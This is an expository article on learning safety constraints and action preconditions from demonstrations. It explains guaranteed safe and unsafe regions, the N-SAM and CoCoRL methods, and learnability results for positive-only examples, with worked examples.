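# Conservative estimates of safety constraints inferred from demonstrations

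## What it means to infer a safety limit cautiously

Inverse constraint learning infers an unknown rule from the behaviour of agents who obey it. The rule, called a constraint, separates permitted states, actions or policies from forbidden ones, and it applies whatever the agent's task. The evidence comes from demonstrations, which are records of the states an agent passed through and the actions it took while performing a task. The demonstrator may be a person driving a car, a person guiding a robot arm, or another program. Unless stated otherwise, the demonstrator is assumed to respect the constraint.

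Some methods return a single best guess at the rule, while others return only the parts of it that follow from the demonstrations and the stated assumptions, and leave the rest undetermined.

The main reason to learn a rule from behaviour is that people often cannot write it down. *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of merging onto a highway. The right distance to the next car is short in slow, dense traffic and good weather, and longer when traffic is fast or sparse, or the weather is bad. A formula for that distance would be hard to specify, but recordings of competent drivers are comparatively easy to collect.

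*Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization* (Zhang, Chou and Chiu, 2026) compares two approaches to inferring constraints from demonstrations. Inverse optimal control relies on good demonstrations being nearly optimal. It needs few of them, but it usually requires a known model of the system's dynamics and a known general form for the constraint. Inverse constrained reinforcement learning can handle unknown dynamics and represent the constraint as a neural network, but it usually needs far more data, may violate the constraint during training, and offers few guarantees about the accuracy of the result.

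### Rewards, costs and constrained decision processes

Both traditions describe an agent making a sequence of choices. In a Markov decision process, the agent in state s picks an action a, receives a reward r(s, a) that measures success at the task, and moves to a next state with a probability that depends only on s and a. A policy π gives the probability of choosing each action in each state. The goal is to find the policy with the highest expected total reward, where a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 makes later rewards count for less.

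A constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) adds cost functions c₁, …, cₙ and a limit ξᵢ on each. Lindner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards*, take the definition from a 1999 book by Altman. The agent's problem becomes:

maximise E[ Σₜ γᵗ r(sₜ, aₜ) ] subject to E[ Σₜ γᵗ cᵢ(sₜ, aₜ) ] ≤ ξᵢ for every i

The costs are expected totals, so a positive limit is a soft constraint: it allows an occasional high-cost run as long as the average stays within the limit. If costs cannot be negative and the limit is zero, the constraint is hard, and the agent may never incur any cost. A speed limit is a hard constraint, for example, because exceeding it incurs a cost of 1 and the permitted total is 0. Individual states, or speeds, can be called safe or unsafe under a hard constraint, but under a soft constraint only a whole policy can, because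 the cost depends on how often the agent ends up in each state.

### Why a penalty is a poor substitute

An older technique, inverse reinforcement learning, infers a reward function from behaviour. That reward can include a rule as a penalty for doing the forbidden thing, but Liu and colleagues show with a small example why this transfers badly. The shortest path to a goal earns 10 and passes through a certain place; the next shortest earns 9 and avoids it. The demonstrators always take the second. Their choice fits two explanations: the place is forbidden, or passing through it carries a penalty of, say, 1.5, which would leave the short path worth 8.5. Now suppose that in a new task the detour earns only 8. An agent that has learned the constraint still takes the detour, but an agent that has learned the penalty goes through the forbidden place, because 8.5 is more than 8.

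Lindner and colleagues prove that in some CMDPs, any reward that inverse reinforcement learning could return has unsafe optimal policies. This can happen because every optimal policy in a CMDP may have to randomise, whereas an ordinary decision process always has a deterministic optimal policy. They also prove that when two demonstrators have different, known rewards but the same constraint, there may be no single penalty that explains the behaviour of both.

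### Consistent hypotheses

The cautious form of the inverse problem starts from a family of candidate constraints. In the notation of Chou, Ozay and Berenson (2020), in *Learning Constraints from Locally-Optimal Demonstrations under Cost Function Uncertainty*, each candidate has a parameter θ, and it permits a point p (a state, an action or some feature of them) when g(p, θ) ≤ 0. A candidate is a consistent hypothesis if it agrees with all the demonstrations and with the assumptions about the demonstrator. Call the set of consistent hypotheses F. Then:

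- the guaranteed safe region is the set of points with g(p, θ) ≤ 0 for every θ in F;
- the guaranteed unsafe region is the set of points with g(p, θ) > 0 for every θ in F;
- the undecided region is everything else.

These names are justified because, if the assumptions hold, the true constraint is a member of F. It therefore permits whatever every member of F permits and forbids whatever every member forbids. This argument doesn't use probabilities or depend on which member of F looks most plausible.

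To classify a point, Chou and colleagues use a solver to look for two hypotheses consistent with the demonstrations, one that forbids the point and one that permits it. The point is guaranteed safe if no consistent hypothesis forbids it, guaranteed unsafe if none permits it, and undecided if the solver finds both.

Further evidence can only remove hypotheses from F, so both guaranteed regions can only grow or stay the same. Weaker assumptions admit more hypotheses, which can shrink both regions. A false assumption is worse than a weak one because it may remove the true constraint from F, and then the proof no longer applies.

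### An unknown speed limit

*Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Scobee and Sastry, 2019) illustrates a constraint with a general model of cars that allows 500 km/h and a road where the law allows only 100. A smaller example shows the three regions. A road has a limit of 50 km/h, which the learner does not know, though it does know that the rule is a single maximum speed in whole km/h. Law-abiding drivers have driven at up to 42 km/h on the road, and other evidence shows that 55 is forbidden. The limit must therefore be one of the thirteen whole numbers from 42 to 54.

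| Speed (km/h) | What the thirteen candidate limits imply | Status | Under the true limit of 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| up to 42 | all permit it | guaranteed safe | permitted |
| 43 to 50 | they disagree | undecided | permitted |
| 51 to 54 | they disagree | undecided | forbidden |
| 55 and above | all forbid it | guaranteed unsafe | forbidden |

A planner that keeps to the guaranteed safe region drives at 42 km/h, which is 8 km/h below the legal limit. One that only avoids the guaranteed unsafe region may drive at 54 km/h and break the law, even though its estimate of the rule is also correct.

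How much the first planner loses depends on coverage, meaning how much of the true safe set and its boundary the demonstrations reach. With one more driver at 49 km/h, the planner would be only 1 km/h short of the true limit. The assumption of a single maximum matters just as much. If any set of speeds might be forbidden, the demonstrations show only that the recorded speeds are safe, and evidence about 55 km/h can't be used to draw conclusions about 60.

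### Two meanings of "conservative"

Authors call an estimate conservative when it covers less than the true set, but the term is ambiguous because that set can be the safe set or the unsafe set. Lindner and colleagues use it for an estimate of the safe set that lies wholly inside the true one. In the example, this estimate contains the speeds up to 42, and a planner can rely on it. Chou, Berenson and Ozay (2018), in *Learning Constraints from Demonstrations*, use it for an estimate of the unsafe set that contains only what every consistent hypothesis forbids. In the example, this estimate contains the speeds from 55 up. It is just as sound, but it doesn't assure a planner that any speed below 55 is safe.

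The 2020 paper by Chou and colleagues uses "conservative" for both the guaranteed safe region and the guaranteed unsafe region, but it labels the resulting paths differently. A planned path that stays in the guaranteed safe region is "guaranteed safe". If that region is too small to contain any path to the goal, a planner can fall back on paths that avoid the guaranteed unsafe region, but these are only "not definitely unsafe", a much weaker label than it sounds. Readers of this literature therefore have to check which region "conservative" describes.

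Much of inverse constrained reinforcement learning leans towards inferring the smallest constraint that explains the demonstrations, which does not protect a planner. *Benchmarking Constraint Inference in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) defines the goal as finding the minimum constraint set that best explains the expert data. *Provably Efficient Exploration in Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Yue, Li and Liu, 2024) recovers a set of feasible cost functions instead of one, but keeps only those that forbid no more than the expert's behaviour requires. In the road example above, the smallest constraint that fits is a limit of 54.

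A good reason for the preference goes back to Scobee and Sastry, who choose the constraint that makes the demonstrations most probable, assuming that agents favour high-reward runs. Forbidding a run that nobody demonstrated always makes the demonstrated runs more probable, because the probability is divided among fewer runs. If any constraint is allowed, the best-scoring one therefore forbids everything outside the demonstrations, which makes it useless for any new task. Scobee and Sastry avoid this by adding simple constraints one at a time, starting with the most informative, and stopping when the fit barely improves.

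The drawback of this caution is that the algorithm misses rules that hardly affected the demonstrators. In a grid-world test, it did not recover a real ban on moving diagonally up and to the left, because agents heading for the demonstrators' goal would almost never have made that move anyway. An agent with a different goal might make the move and break the rule.

The method in *Confidence Aware Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2024) aims to infer a constraint at least as strict as the true one, at a confidence level the user picks. *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints* (Papadopoulos and Vouros, 2026) describes two ways a policy can go wrong when the demonstrations don't settle which states are safe. It can avoid everything the demonstrators did not do, or it can pass through doubtful states because the rewards there look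 high.

### Two sources of evidence

If a demonstrator was in a state, we can infer that being in that state is permitted. This inference assumes only that the demonstrator obeys the safety constraints, so it works even for clumsy drivers and drivers whose destination is unknown. Lindner and colleagues base their safety guarantee on this inference alone, and they obtain the guarantee by taking the convex hull of the demonstrators' average behaviour.

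A demonstration reveals almost nothing directly about what is forbidden. The learner has to infer it from what the demonstrator avoided. If the demonstrator could have done better by going somewhere and did not, something must have prevented it. Zhang and colleagues state this as a lemma. If a demonstrator's run is the best the constraint allows, then any alternative sequence of actions that starts from a point on that run and earns strictly more, counting the best permitted continuation afterwards, must break the constraint at some step. Otherwise the demonstrator could have followed it without breaking the constraint, and the original run would not have been the best. Zhang and colleagues do not expect these conditions to hold exactly in practice, and they use the lemma as a guide for training, not as a guarantee.

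The comparison has to be strict. An alternative that earns less is uninformative, and so is one that earns the same, since the demonstrator may have picked one of two equally good routes. Yue and colleagues are not quite consistent about ties. Their informal account treats an equally rewarding route that departs from the expert's as a violation, but their formal condition counts only actions that would have earned strictly more.

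In 2018 Chou and colleagues counted the unsafe sets compatible with four demonstrations on a grid of 25 cells. Knowing which cells the demonstrators had passed through left 256 possibilities. Each shorter route they had passed up must cross at least one forbidden cell, and adding this information cut the number to 3. (On larger grids, integer programs replace the counting.) The last three sets could not be told apart, because every shorter route through one of the two doubtful cells also went through the other. At least one of the two is forbidden, but no demonstration of this kind can show which. A method that insists on the smallest constraint would have to pick one of them and could pick the wrong one.

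### How demonstrators mislead

An inefficient demonstrator respects the constraint but does the task less well than the constraint allows, as did the drivers who reached 42 under a limit of 50. A learner who assumed they were in a hurry and perfectly efficient would wrongly conclude that 43 is forbidden.

In their 2018 paper, Chou and colleagues remedy this by bounding the inefficiency of the demonstrations. If a demonstration's cost is at most 1 + δ times the best lawful cost, then only alternatives whose cost is below the demonstration's cost divided by 1 + δ are certain to be forbidden. Suppose the drivers want to save time and take at most 30% longer than necessary. The best lawful speed is then at most 42 × 1.3 = 54.6 km/h, so 55 is forbidden, and this could be the "other evidence" of the example. With a looser bound of 50%, the guaranteed unsafe region would begin only at 64.

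In the driving example, overestimating how good the drivers are makes the planner slower but no less safe. This is specific to rules with a single threshold. If the learner knows that a room contains exactly one obstacle of known size, a mistaken proof that it stands in one corner also wrongly implies that the other corners are clear.

If a demonstrator sometimes breaks the rule, the evidence about what is safe becomes unreliable, and a planner depends on that evidence most. One recorded driver at 58 makes every speed up to 58 look guaranteed safe. If the learner also has proof that 55 is forbidden, it can detect the contradiction because no candidate limit fits the data. Without such proof, nothing in the data reveals the error. Scobee and Sastry therefore require every demonstration to be free of violations and warn that their method may otherwise learn a less restrictive constraint.

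A demonstrator may be perfectly obedient and efficient while pursuing an aim the learner doesn't know. A driver who goes 42 to save fuel has no reason to drive at 55, so avoiding that speed is not evidence that it is forbidden. The demonstration still proves that 42 is safe, because that inference doesn't depend on the driver's aim. *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (2026) identifies two restrictive assumptions in earlier work, that all the demonstrations come from one type of expert and that the learner fully knows the expert's reward in advance. Recordings of ordinary traffic satisfy neither assumption, since drivers have different destinations and driving preferences, and the learner knows none of them.

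## Preconditions of actions learned from successful plans

An automated planner searches for a sequence of actions that leads from a starting state to a goal. It uses an action model, which lists each action's effects and the preconditions a state must meet before the planner may use that action. These models are hard to write correctly by hand, and the planner can't learn by trial and error where a failed plan has serious consequences. *Learning Safe Numeric Planning Action Models* (Mordoch, Shperberg and colleagues, 2023) instead learns the model from records of successful plans.

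The unknown constraint here is a precondition, and a demonstration is the record of one successful plan. Such records are better evidence than most. A speeding driver still arrives, but an action whose precondition fails cannot go ahead at all, so a successful plan contains no violations. (This supposes that the record is accurate and complete, as Mordoch and colleagues do.)

A learned model is called safe if every action it permits in a state can actually be executed there and leads to the state the model predicts.

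### Building a precondition from recorded states

One of their test domains, Farmland, has an action that moves a worker from one farm to another. The farms must be adjacent, and the first must have at least one worker. Their algorithm, N-SAM, is not given these conditions, but it is given a list of the facts and quantities that could matter, including the number of workers on each farm and the running cost of the plan. It then proceeds as follows.

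1. For yes/no facts, it starts by assuming that every fact that could concern the action, and the negation of every such fact, is a precondition. It then strikes out each one that was false in some state where the action worked.
2. For quantities, it writes down all the values just before each successful use of the action. Each use becomes a point in a space with one dimension per quantity.
3. It computes the convex hull of these points, the smallest convex shape that contains them all. The faces of the hull are linear inequalities, and these become the numeric precondition.
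4. It fits the values after the action as a linear function of the values before it, which gives the numeric effects.

Step 3 needs at least one more point than the space has dimensions, and the points must not all lie in a flat slice of the space. If they do, N-SAM bars the action in every state. The improved version, N-SAM\*, builds the hull inside the slice and requires the state to lie in that slice.

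Suppose the records show three uses of the Farmland action, with values (2, 0, 1), (1, 0, 1) and (11, 0, 0) for the number of workers on the first farm, the number on the second and the cost. The three points lie in a plane and so enclose no volume in three dimensions, which leads N-SAM to bar the action. N-SAM\* permits it within the triangle they form. The learned precondition is safe but much narrower than the true one. It rules out sending a worker to a farm that already has one, because the second farm was empty every time. It also ties the number of workers to the running cost, which doesn't affect whether the action works.

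### Why the plans are sound

The proof assumes that the true numeric precondition is a list of linear inequalities that must all hold. The points that satisfy such a list form a convex set. This set contains every recorded point, so it also contains their convex hull. Any point that satisfies the learned precondition therefore also satisfies the true one.

A similar argument applies to the effects. If the true effect is linear, any linear function that fits the records exactly is also correct throughout their convex hull. Each action in a plan therefore works and leads to the predicted state, so the plan reaches the goal. A roundabout plan is as good a demonstration as a short one, and may be better because it passes through more states.

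Mordoch and colleagues also prove that no safe learner with the same records and assumptions can permit more than N-SAM\* does. For any state outside the hull, there is a linear inequality that every recorded point satisfies but that state violates. This inequality is consistent with every demonstration, so it could be the true precondition, and a safe learner can therefore permit the action only inside the hull.

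The method extends to curved preconditions if a person supplies the highest polynomial degree. With degree 2 and values x = 3 and y = 5, the algorithm adds the quantities xy = 15, x² = 9 and y² = 25. The number of dimensions grows quickly this way, and the hull software handles at most eight. In two of the ten test domains, the researchers had to tell the algorithm which products mattered.

Rounding is a harder problem because the proof assumes exact arithmetic. If each predicted effect is off by at most ε and plans have at most ℓ steps, the plans still run as long as every recorded state lies at least ℓ·ε inside the true boundary. Even then, the guarantee doesn't cover goals that involve quantities.

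### What the experiments found

The researchers generated 100 solved problems per domain, learned from 80 and tested on the other 20, and rotated the split five times. They compared their algorithms, N-SAM and N-SAM\*, with PlanMiner, a program that learns numeric action models by symbolic regression and classification and offers no safety guarantee. Precision is the share of the uses a model permits that are truly permitted. N-SAM and N-SAM\* had a precision of 1.00 in every domain and produced no inapplicable plans.

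| Domain | N-SAM\* recall | PlanMiner precision | PlanMiner recall | Test problems with an inapplicable PlanMiner plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counters | 0.64 | 0.83 | 1.00 | 31% |
| Depots | 0.36 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 4% |
| Farmland | 0.35 | 0.57 | 0.90 | 75% |
| Sailing | 0.31 | 0.90 | 1.00 | 100% |
| Rovers | 0.44 | 1.00 | 0.86 | 36% |
| Zenotravel | 0.65 | 0.99 | 0.96 | 1% |

(Precision and recall are for the full 80 demonstrations; the last column is an average.)

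In Sailing, the most instructive case, nine in ten of PlanMiner's permissions were correct, but all its plans were inapplicable. One wrong permission is enough to make a plan inapplicable, and a planner that searches for any route to the goal is probably quite good at finding the wrong permissions.

Safety lowers recall, as the table shows, and recall was even lower in two domains not in the table, Satellite (0.13) and Minecraft (0.03). Some of the loss comes from accidental regularities in the demonstrations. In Rovers, the learned model lets a rover report on rock samples only if it also carries soil equipment. In Minecraft, where the goal is to make a pogo stick, no demonstration continued after the agent had one, so the learned model permits no actions from that point on.

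Low recall matters less than these figures suggest, because a planner needs only one permitted sequence of actions that reaches the goal. N-SAM\* solved more test problems than PlanMiner in Counters, Farmland, Sailing and Zenotravel, and mostly fewer in Depots, Rovers and both versions of a delivery domain called Driverlog. In Zenotravel, PlanMiner learned that refuelling adds a full tank to the existing fuel, when it actually sets the fuel to the tank's capacity. Using that model, the planners judged at least 95% of the problems unsolvable. When demonstrations were few, N-SAM\* solved 75% of the Zenotravel problems, while plain N-SAM solved none.

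### Learning from positive examples with one-sided error

The question of how many demonstrations a safe learner needs before its model is useful is an instance of learning from positive examples, a problem Valiant posed in 1984. The learner sees random examples from inside an unknown set. With probability at least 1 − δ, it must return a set that contains nothing from outside the true one and misses at most a fraction ε of future examples. Its error is therefore one-sided, meaning that it may leave out permitted points but not include forbidden ones. A family of sets is learnable only if the number of examples needed can be fixed in advance, regardless of which member is the true set and how the examples are distributed.

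In 1987, Natarajan began the study of which families are learnable in this sense. *Some Results on Learning* (Natarajan, 1989) proves that a family is learnable with one-sided error if and only if it is closed under intersection and does not contain too many sets. Closed under intersection means that the overlap of any two members is also a member, unless it is empty.

Under the first condition, the guaranteed safe region (the intersection of all members that contain the examples) is itself a member of the family, so it is the smallest consistent hypothesis and the learner returns it. The second condition bounds the fraction of future examples that this region misses. A given set that misses more than a fraction ε of future examples contains all m examples with probability at most (1 − ε)ᵐ. If the family has few members, a moderate m makes it unlikely that any such set contains all m examples.

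To see why closure is necessary, suppose f and g belong to the family but their overlap does not, and all the examples come from the overlap. The true set could then be either f or g, so a safe answer must lie inside both. If the answer must also miss less probability than any single point in the overlap has, it has to be the overlap itself, which is not in the family.

That argument assumes the learner must answer with a member of the family. Shvaytser, and Kivinen in *Learning Reliably and with One-Sided Error* (1995), later dropped this requirement. As Hanneke, Velegkas and colleagues (2026) explain in *What is Learnable in Valiant's Theory of the Learnable?*, the intersection of all consistent hypotheses is still the best safe answer, whether or not it belongs to the family. Learnability then depends on how complex these intersections can become, as measured by the VC dimension, the largest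 number of points from which a family can pick out every possible subset.

### Why half-planes fail

A half-plane is the set of points on one side of a straight line, described by a single linear inequality in two variables. Half-planes have a VC dimension of 3, but their intersections include all convex polygons and have infinite VC dimension. Given any number of points on a circle, a polygon with some of them as corners contains those points and none of the others, so the intersections can pick out every subset of arbitrarily many points.

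Mordoch and colleagues show that this negative result also applies to planning. They turn any problem of learning from positive examples into a planning domain with one action. The action's precondition is the unknown set, and no plan can reach the goal without using the action. A learner that was safe and almost always useful in that domain would solve the original problem. Citing Goldberg's *PAC-Learning Geometrical Figures* (1992), they conclude that preconditions consisting of one linear inequality in two variables, such as x ≤ y, cannot be learned safely.

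For example, let x be the weight of a load and y the capacity of a truck, and suppose the tasks correspond to points spread evenly around a circle inside the permitted half-plane. A new task falls at a new point on the circle, and some straight line separates that point from all the recorded ones. Some hypothesis consistent with the demonstrations therefore forbids the new task, so a safe learner must refuse it, no matter how many demonstrations it has seen.

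The result is compatible with N-SAM, which accepts linear inequalities in any number of variables. N-SAM returns a safe precondition when the true one is x ≤ y, but no number of demonstrations fixed in advance guarantees that this precondition will be useful. When tasks are spread over an area rather than along a circle, the hull gradually fills that area. The impossibility also applies only to learning over the whole family of inequalities. If the rule is already known to have the form x − y ≤ c, the learner only has to find c, which is easy.

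Learning preconditions that contain an "or" fails for an even simpler reason, a result that Mordoch and colleagues take from Kivinen. Suppose an action works when the temperature is below some value or above some higher value, and the learner knows neither value. The forbidden band could lie between any two neighbouring recorded temperatures, however close, so only the recorded temperatures themselves are guaranteed safe.

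Boxes are the most general family that Mordoch and colleagues list as learnable. A box sets a lower and an upper limit on each quantity, and the overlap of two boxes is also a box. In the Farmland example, the smallest box around the three records includes the state (11, 0, 1), which the triangle leaves out. The true rule permits that state, and a learner could permit it too if the rule were known to be a box.

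### How many demonstrations are enough

Suppose a continuous quantity has an unknown upper limit, and the learner permits everything up to the largest value seen in n independent demonstrations. If the next task is drawn the same way, each of the n + 1 values is equally likely to be the largest, since ties have probability zero. The next value therefore exceeds all the earlier ones with probability 1/(n + 1).

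A box in d dimensions has 2d faces. The next task falls outside the smallest box around the n demonstrations only if it lies beyond at least one face, and the chance of this is 1/(n + 1) for each face. The chance that the task falls outside the box is therefore at most 2d/(n + 1), even if the quantities are related to one another.

| Demonstrations | One upper limit | Box in 3 dimensions, at most | Box in 6 dimensions, at most |
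|---|---|---|---|
| 19 | 5% | 30% | 60% |
| 99 | 1% | 6% | 12% |
| 999 | 0.1% | 0.6% | 1.2% |

These figures are averages over all possible sets of demonstrations, and an unlucky set can do worse. With one upper limit, the learner misses more than 5% of future tasks only if none of the n demonstrations falls in the top 5%, which has probability 0.95ⁿ. This probability drops below 5% with 59 demonstrations. Natarajan's general formula is looser and requires 166 demonstrations for the same assurance when a speed limit is known to be one of 200 whole numbers. For intersection-closed families in general, Auer and Ortner prove that on the order of (D log D + log(1/δ))/ε examples are enough for the smallest consistent hypothesis, where D is the VC dimension (2d for boxes in d dimensions).

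In planning, n must be the number of plans, not states, because the states within a plan depend on each other. The calculation still holds if each plan contributes only its highest and lowest values. Yes/no facts also add to the bound, since the next plan may be the first to contradict a superfluous condition, and the chance of this is again at most 1/(n + 1) for each condition. A single action in Rovers can have 88 candidate conditions, so with 80 demonstrations the bound is 88/81, which is uninformative because it exceeds 1.

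The calculation also gives little information about how close the demonstrations come to the true boundary. If nearly all lawful drivers stay below 42 km/h on a road with a limit of 50, a learned limit of 42 excludes few future trips, but the learner does not learn that 50 is allowed.

All of this holds only if future tasks come from the same source as the demonstrations, a requirement Mordoch and colleagues state for their own work. Suppose a warehouse has recorded loads of up to 40 kg and then wins a customer whose parcels all weigh 60 kg. Every new task falls outside the learned range, however many demonstrations there were. The planner is no less safe, but it rejects all the new tasks and is therefore useless for that customer.

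A wrong assumption about the shape of the permitted set affects safety. Suppose the load may not exceed the truck's capacity, but the learner assumes the permitted set is a box. Its demonstrations include a load of 1 on a truck with capacity 2 and a load of 5 on a truck with capacity 6. The smallest box around these two points permits a load of 5 on the truck with capacity 2. Further demonstrations can't correct the mistake, because they can only enlarge the box. A convex hull would be safe here, but it fails when the permitted set is not convex. A forbidden action recorded among the demonstrations would also stretch either shape past the true boundary.

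### Results from 2025 and 2026

Several recent papers return to learning from positive examples, but only the one by Hanneke and colleagues still requires that the learner never permit anything forbidden. They point out that Valiant's original learner could also query whether a chosen point belongs to the set. Such queries make half-spaces (half-planes generalized to any number of dimensions) learnable with one-sided error.

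Their method is easiest to follow in the plane. The learner draws the convex hull of its examples and picks a corner. It extends the two edges that meet there and adds a third line to form a triangle around all the examples. It then queries whether the triangle's three corners are permitted. If they are, so is the whole triangle, because a half-plane is convex. Hanneke and colleagues prove that at least one corner of the hull gives a triangle whose corners are all permitted. Because the learner always outputs a triangle, and triangles are a simple family, the number of examples needed no longer depends on how the tasks are distributed.

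For a planner, the corners of the triangle may lie well outside anything demonstrated, and trying the action there could cause the accident that the method is supposed to prevent. An expert or a reliable simulator would have to answer the queries instead. The result also fails if every variable is binary and the learner may ask only about states that can occur. A half-space can then exclude any single state while permitting all the others, so no small set of answers determines the rest.

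The other papers study a learner that sees only positive examples but may err in both directions, as long as its total error is small. Natarajan had conjectured that closure under intersection remains necessary if such a learner must answer with a member of the family. *Surprises in Proper Positive-Only Learning* (Ben-David, Mansouri and colleagues, 2026) refutes this with a family that contains {1}, {2} and every set {1, 2, i} with i at least 3. A learner that has seen many 1s, many 2s and nothing else cannot answer {1, 2}, which is not in the family, so it answers {1, 2, M}, with M picked at random from a long list. M is usually wrong, but each particular number is so unlikely to come up that the expected error is tiny. This would be a strange safety rule, since the learner nearly always grants a permission for which it has no evidence.

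Half-planes cannot be learned from positive examples alone, even if the learner may err in both directions. When the learner may answer with any set, the condition for learning is still that intersections of sets in the family have finite VC dimension, and intersections of half-planes have infinite VC dimension. Ben-David, Mansouri and Mehrotra (2026), in *Deterministic Proper Positive-Only Learning Is Independent of ZFC*, study learners that must answer with a set from the family and may not use random choices. They prove that, for one family, the existence of such a learner can be neither proved nor disproved from the standard axioms of mathematics. This does not affect planning in practice, because the question has a definite answer on every countable domain, which includes anything a computer can store.

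*Smoothed Analysis of Learning from Positive Samples* (Lee, Mehrotra and Zampetakis, 2025) shows that half-planes, and every other family of finite VC dimension, are learnable when the learner also receives unlabelled points from a reference distribution. The main requirement is that anything rare in the reference distribution is also rare among the real cases. This could suit many planning problems, where unlabelled states are easy to generate. But the guarantee only limits the average error over the real cases, so the learner may still permit some forbidden states. This matters because a planner doesn't visit states at random. In Sailing, PlanMiner's permissions were 90% correct on the test states, but none of its plans could be carried out.

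## A safe set built from the averages of safe policies

N-SAM obtains safe preconditions by drawing a convex hull around recorded states. Lindner and colleagues apply the same idea to whole policies. Their method, Convex Constraint Learning for Reinforcement Learning (CoCoRL), handles soft constraints. The demonstrations come from several policies that satisfy the same unknown limits on the same unknown costs. Each policy has a different reward, which is also unknown.

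Liu and colleagues note that other methods usually assume a known reward because many combinations of a reward and a constraint explain the same demonstrations equally well, and knowing the reward narrows them down. CoCoRL can do without the reward because it relies only on the demonstrations being safe, not on explaining them.

### Feature expectations

CoCoRL describes each state and action by d features, which are numbers between 0 and 1 that a person has chosen. One feature might be 1 whenever a car is speeding and 0 otherwise. The feature expectations of a policy π are the expected discounted totals of these numbers:

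f(π) = E[ Σₜ γᵗ f(sₜ, aₜ) ]

The term comes from Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, who used the quantity to imitate an expert whose reward was unknown. With γ = 0.9, the weights 1, 0.9, 0.81 and so on add up to 10. A car that always speeds therefore has a total of 10 for the speeding feature, and one that speeds with probability ½ at every step has an expected total of 5.

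CoCoRL's central assumption is that every cost is a weighted sum of the features, cⱼ(s, a) = φⱼ · f(s, a), although the learner doesn't know the weights φⱼ. The expected total cost of a policy is then the same weighted sum of its feature expectations:

Jⱼ(π) = φⱼ · f(π)

Two policies with the same feature expectations therefore have the same costs, even if they behave differently. If there are finitely many states and actions, the learner can always satisfy the assumption by using one feature for each state-action pair. The weights are then the costs of the pairs.

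### Why mixtures of safe policies are safe

Abbeel and Ng mix two policies by flipping a biased coin once, at the start of a run. With probability λ the agent follows π₁ throughout, and otherwise it follows π₂ throughout. The feature expectations of the mixture are λf(π₁) + (1 − λ)f(π₂). If both policies are safe, then for every constraint j:

Jⱼ(mixture) = λJⱼ(π₁) + (1 − λ)Jⱼ(π₂) ≤ λξⱼ + (1 − λ)ξⱼ = ξⱼ

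The mixture is therefore safe too. The same argument works for any number of safe policies, and the possible averages of their feature expectations form a convex hull. Any policy whose feature expectations lie in this hull is safe, even if it behaves unlike all the demonstrators, because its costs depend only on its feature expectations.

Suppose that two costs each have a limit of 6, and that one demonstrator's policy has costs of (2, 6) and another's has (6, 2). An even mixture of the two policies has costs of (4, 4), and the other mixtures lie on the straight line between the two policies. The learner sees only the policies' feature expectations, not these costs. But any point between the feature expectations of two safe policies is also safe, whatever the true weights and limits are.

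The true limits may permit much more than this safe set. A policy with costs of (1, 1) is well within both limits, but it isn't on the line segment between (2, 6) and (6, 2), so the two demonstrations don't establish that it is safe. The learner has no information about which features are costly, so it can't infer that going from (4, 4) to (1, 1) is a move in the safe direction.

The coin must be flipped only once, to choose a policy for the whole run, because switching between safe policies partway through can be unsafe. Suppose a robot faces two doors in a row, with a steep staircase behind the second. One policy goes through the first door and stops at the second. Another stops at the first door, but would go through the second if it ever got there. Neither policy sends the robot down the stairs, but if the robot flips a fair coin at each door to decide which policy to follow, it falls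 a quarter of the time. Liu and colleagues note that the cost limit is linear in how often a policy visits each pair of state and action, but not in the policy itself.

*Apprenticeship Learning via Frank-Wolfe* (2019) proves that any mixture of policies can be converted into a single randomised policy with the same value. The standard conversion weights each policy's choice in a state by how often that policy reaches the state. Only the first of the robot's policies reaches the second door, so the converted policy always stops there.

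### From the hull to a new CMDP

Each face of the hull is flat and corresponds to a linear inequality φ̂ · x ≤ ξ̂ that every point in the hull satisfies. CoCoRL treats φ̂ as the weights of a cost and ξ̂ as its limit. Together, these constraints define a CMDP that permits exactly the policies in the hull. The learner finds the best of these policies for a new task by adding the task's reward and running an ordinary CMDP solver.

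The inferred constraints may not resemble the true ones, even in number. For example, three demonstrations that form a triangle in a plane of two features produce three constraints, although the true rule may have only one.

Lindner and colleagues prove in Corollary 1 that the hull is the largest set that can be guaranteed safe on the same evidence. For any policy outside the hull, the true costs and limits could be the inferred ones, which make that policy unsafe and every demonstration safe. All the demonstrators could even be optimal, for instance if each demonstrator's reward were the same for every policy. The data can't exclude this possibility, so a method that permits the outside policy can't guarantee safety. N-SAM\* likewise permits everything that a safe learner can.

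In an appendix, Lindner and colleagues also construct a guaranteed unsafe region, using the stronger assumption that each demonstrator is exactly optimal for a reward on which some policies score higher than others. Each demonstrator's feature expectations must then lie on the boundary of the true safe set, because from a point strictly inside, some permitted change would earn more reward. A policy is therefore unsafe if adding it to the hull would leave one of the demonstrations strictly inside.

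Suppose four optimal demonstrators have feature expectations of (0, 0), (4, 0), (0, 4) and (4, 4). A policy at (6, 6) must be unsafe, because if it were safe, the demonstration at (4, 4) would lie strictly inside the enlarged hull. The safety of a policy at (5, 3) is undecided, because (4, 4) would still be a corner if the hull included that policy.

### Why inferring a reward can be unsafe

Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning can't offer CoCoRL's guarantee. A decision process with one state and two actions is enough to prove this. At each step, driving fast has a reward of 1 and a cost of 1, while driving slowly has a reward and cost of 0. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, always driving fast has a total discounted cost of 10. If the limit is 5, the best permitted policy drives fast half the time.

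A reward that makes this policy optimal without any constraint must value the two actions equally, since otherwise it would be better always to take the more valuable one. But such a reward makes every policy optimal, including always driving fast, which reaches twice the limit. Every reward that explains the demonstration therefore has an unsafe optimal policy. This is Proposition 1 of Lindner and colleagues.

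Their Proposition 2 concerns a penalty that all tasks share. A second demonstrator who earns 2 for each fast step and faces the same cost and limit would also drive fast half the time. A penalty on fast driving must be exactly 1 to explain the first demonstrator and exactly 2 to explain the second, so no shared penalty explains both, even though the learner knows both rewards.

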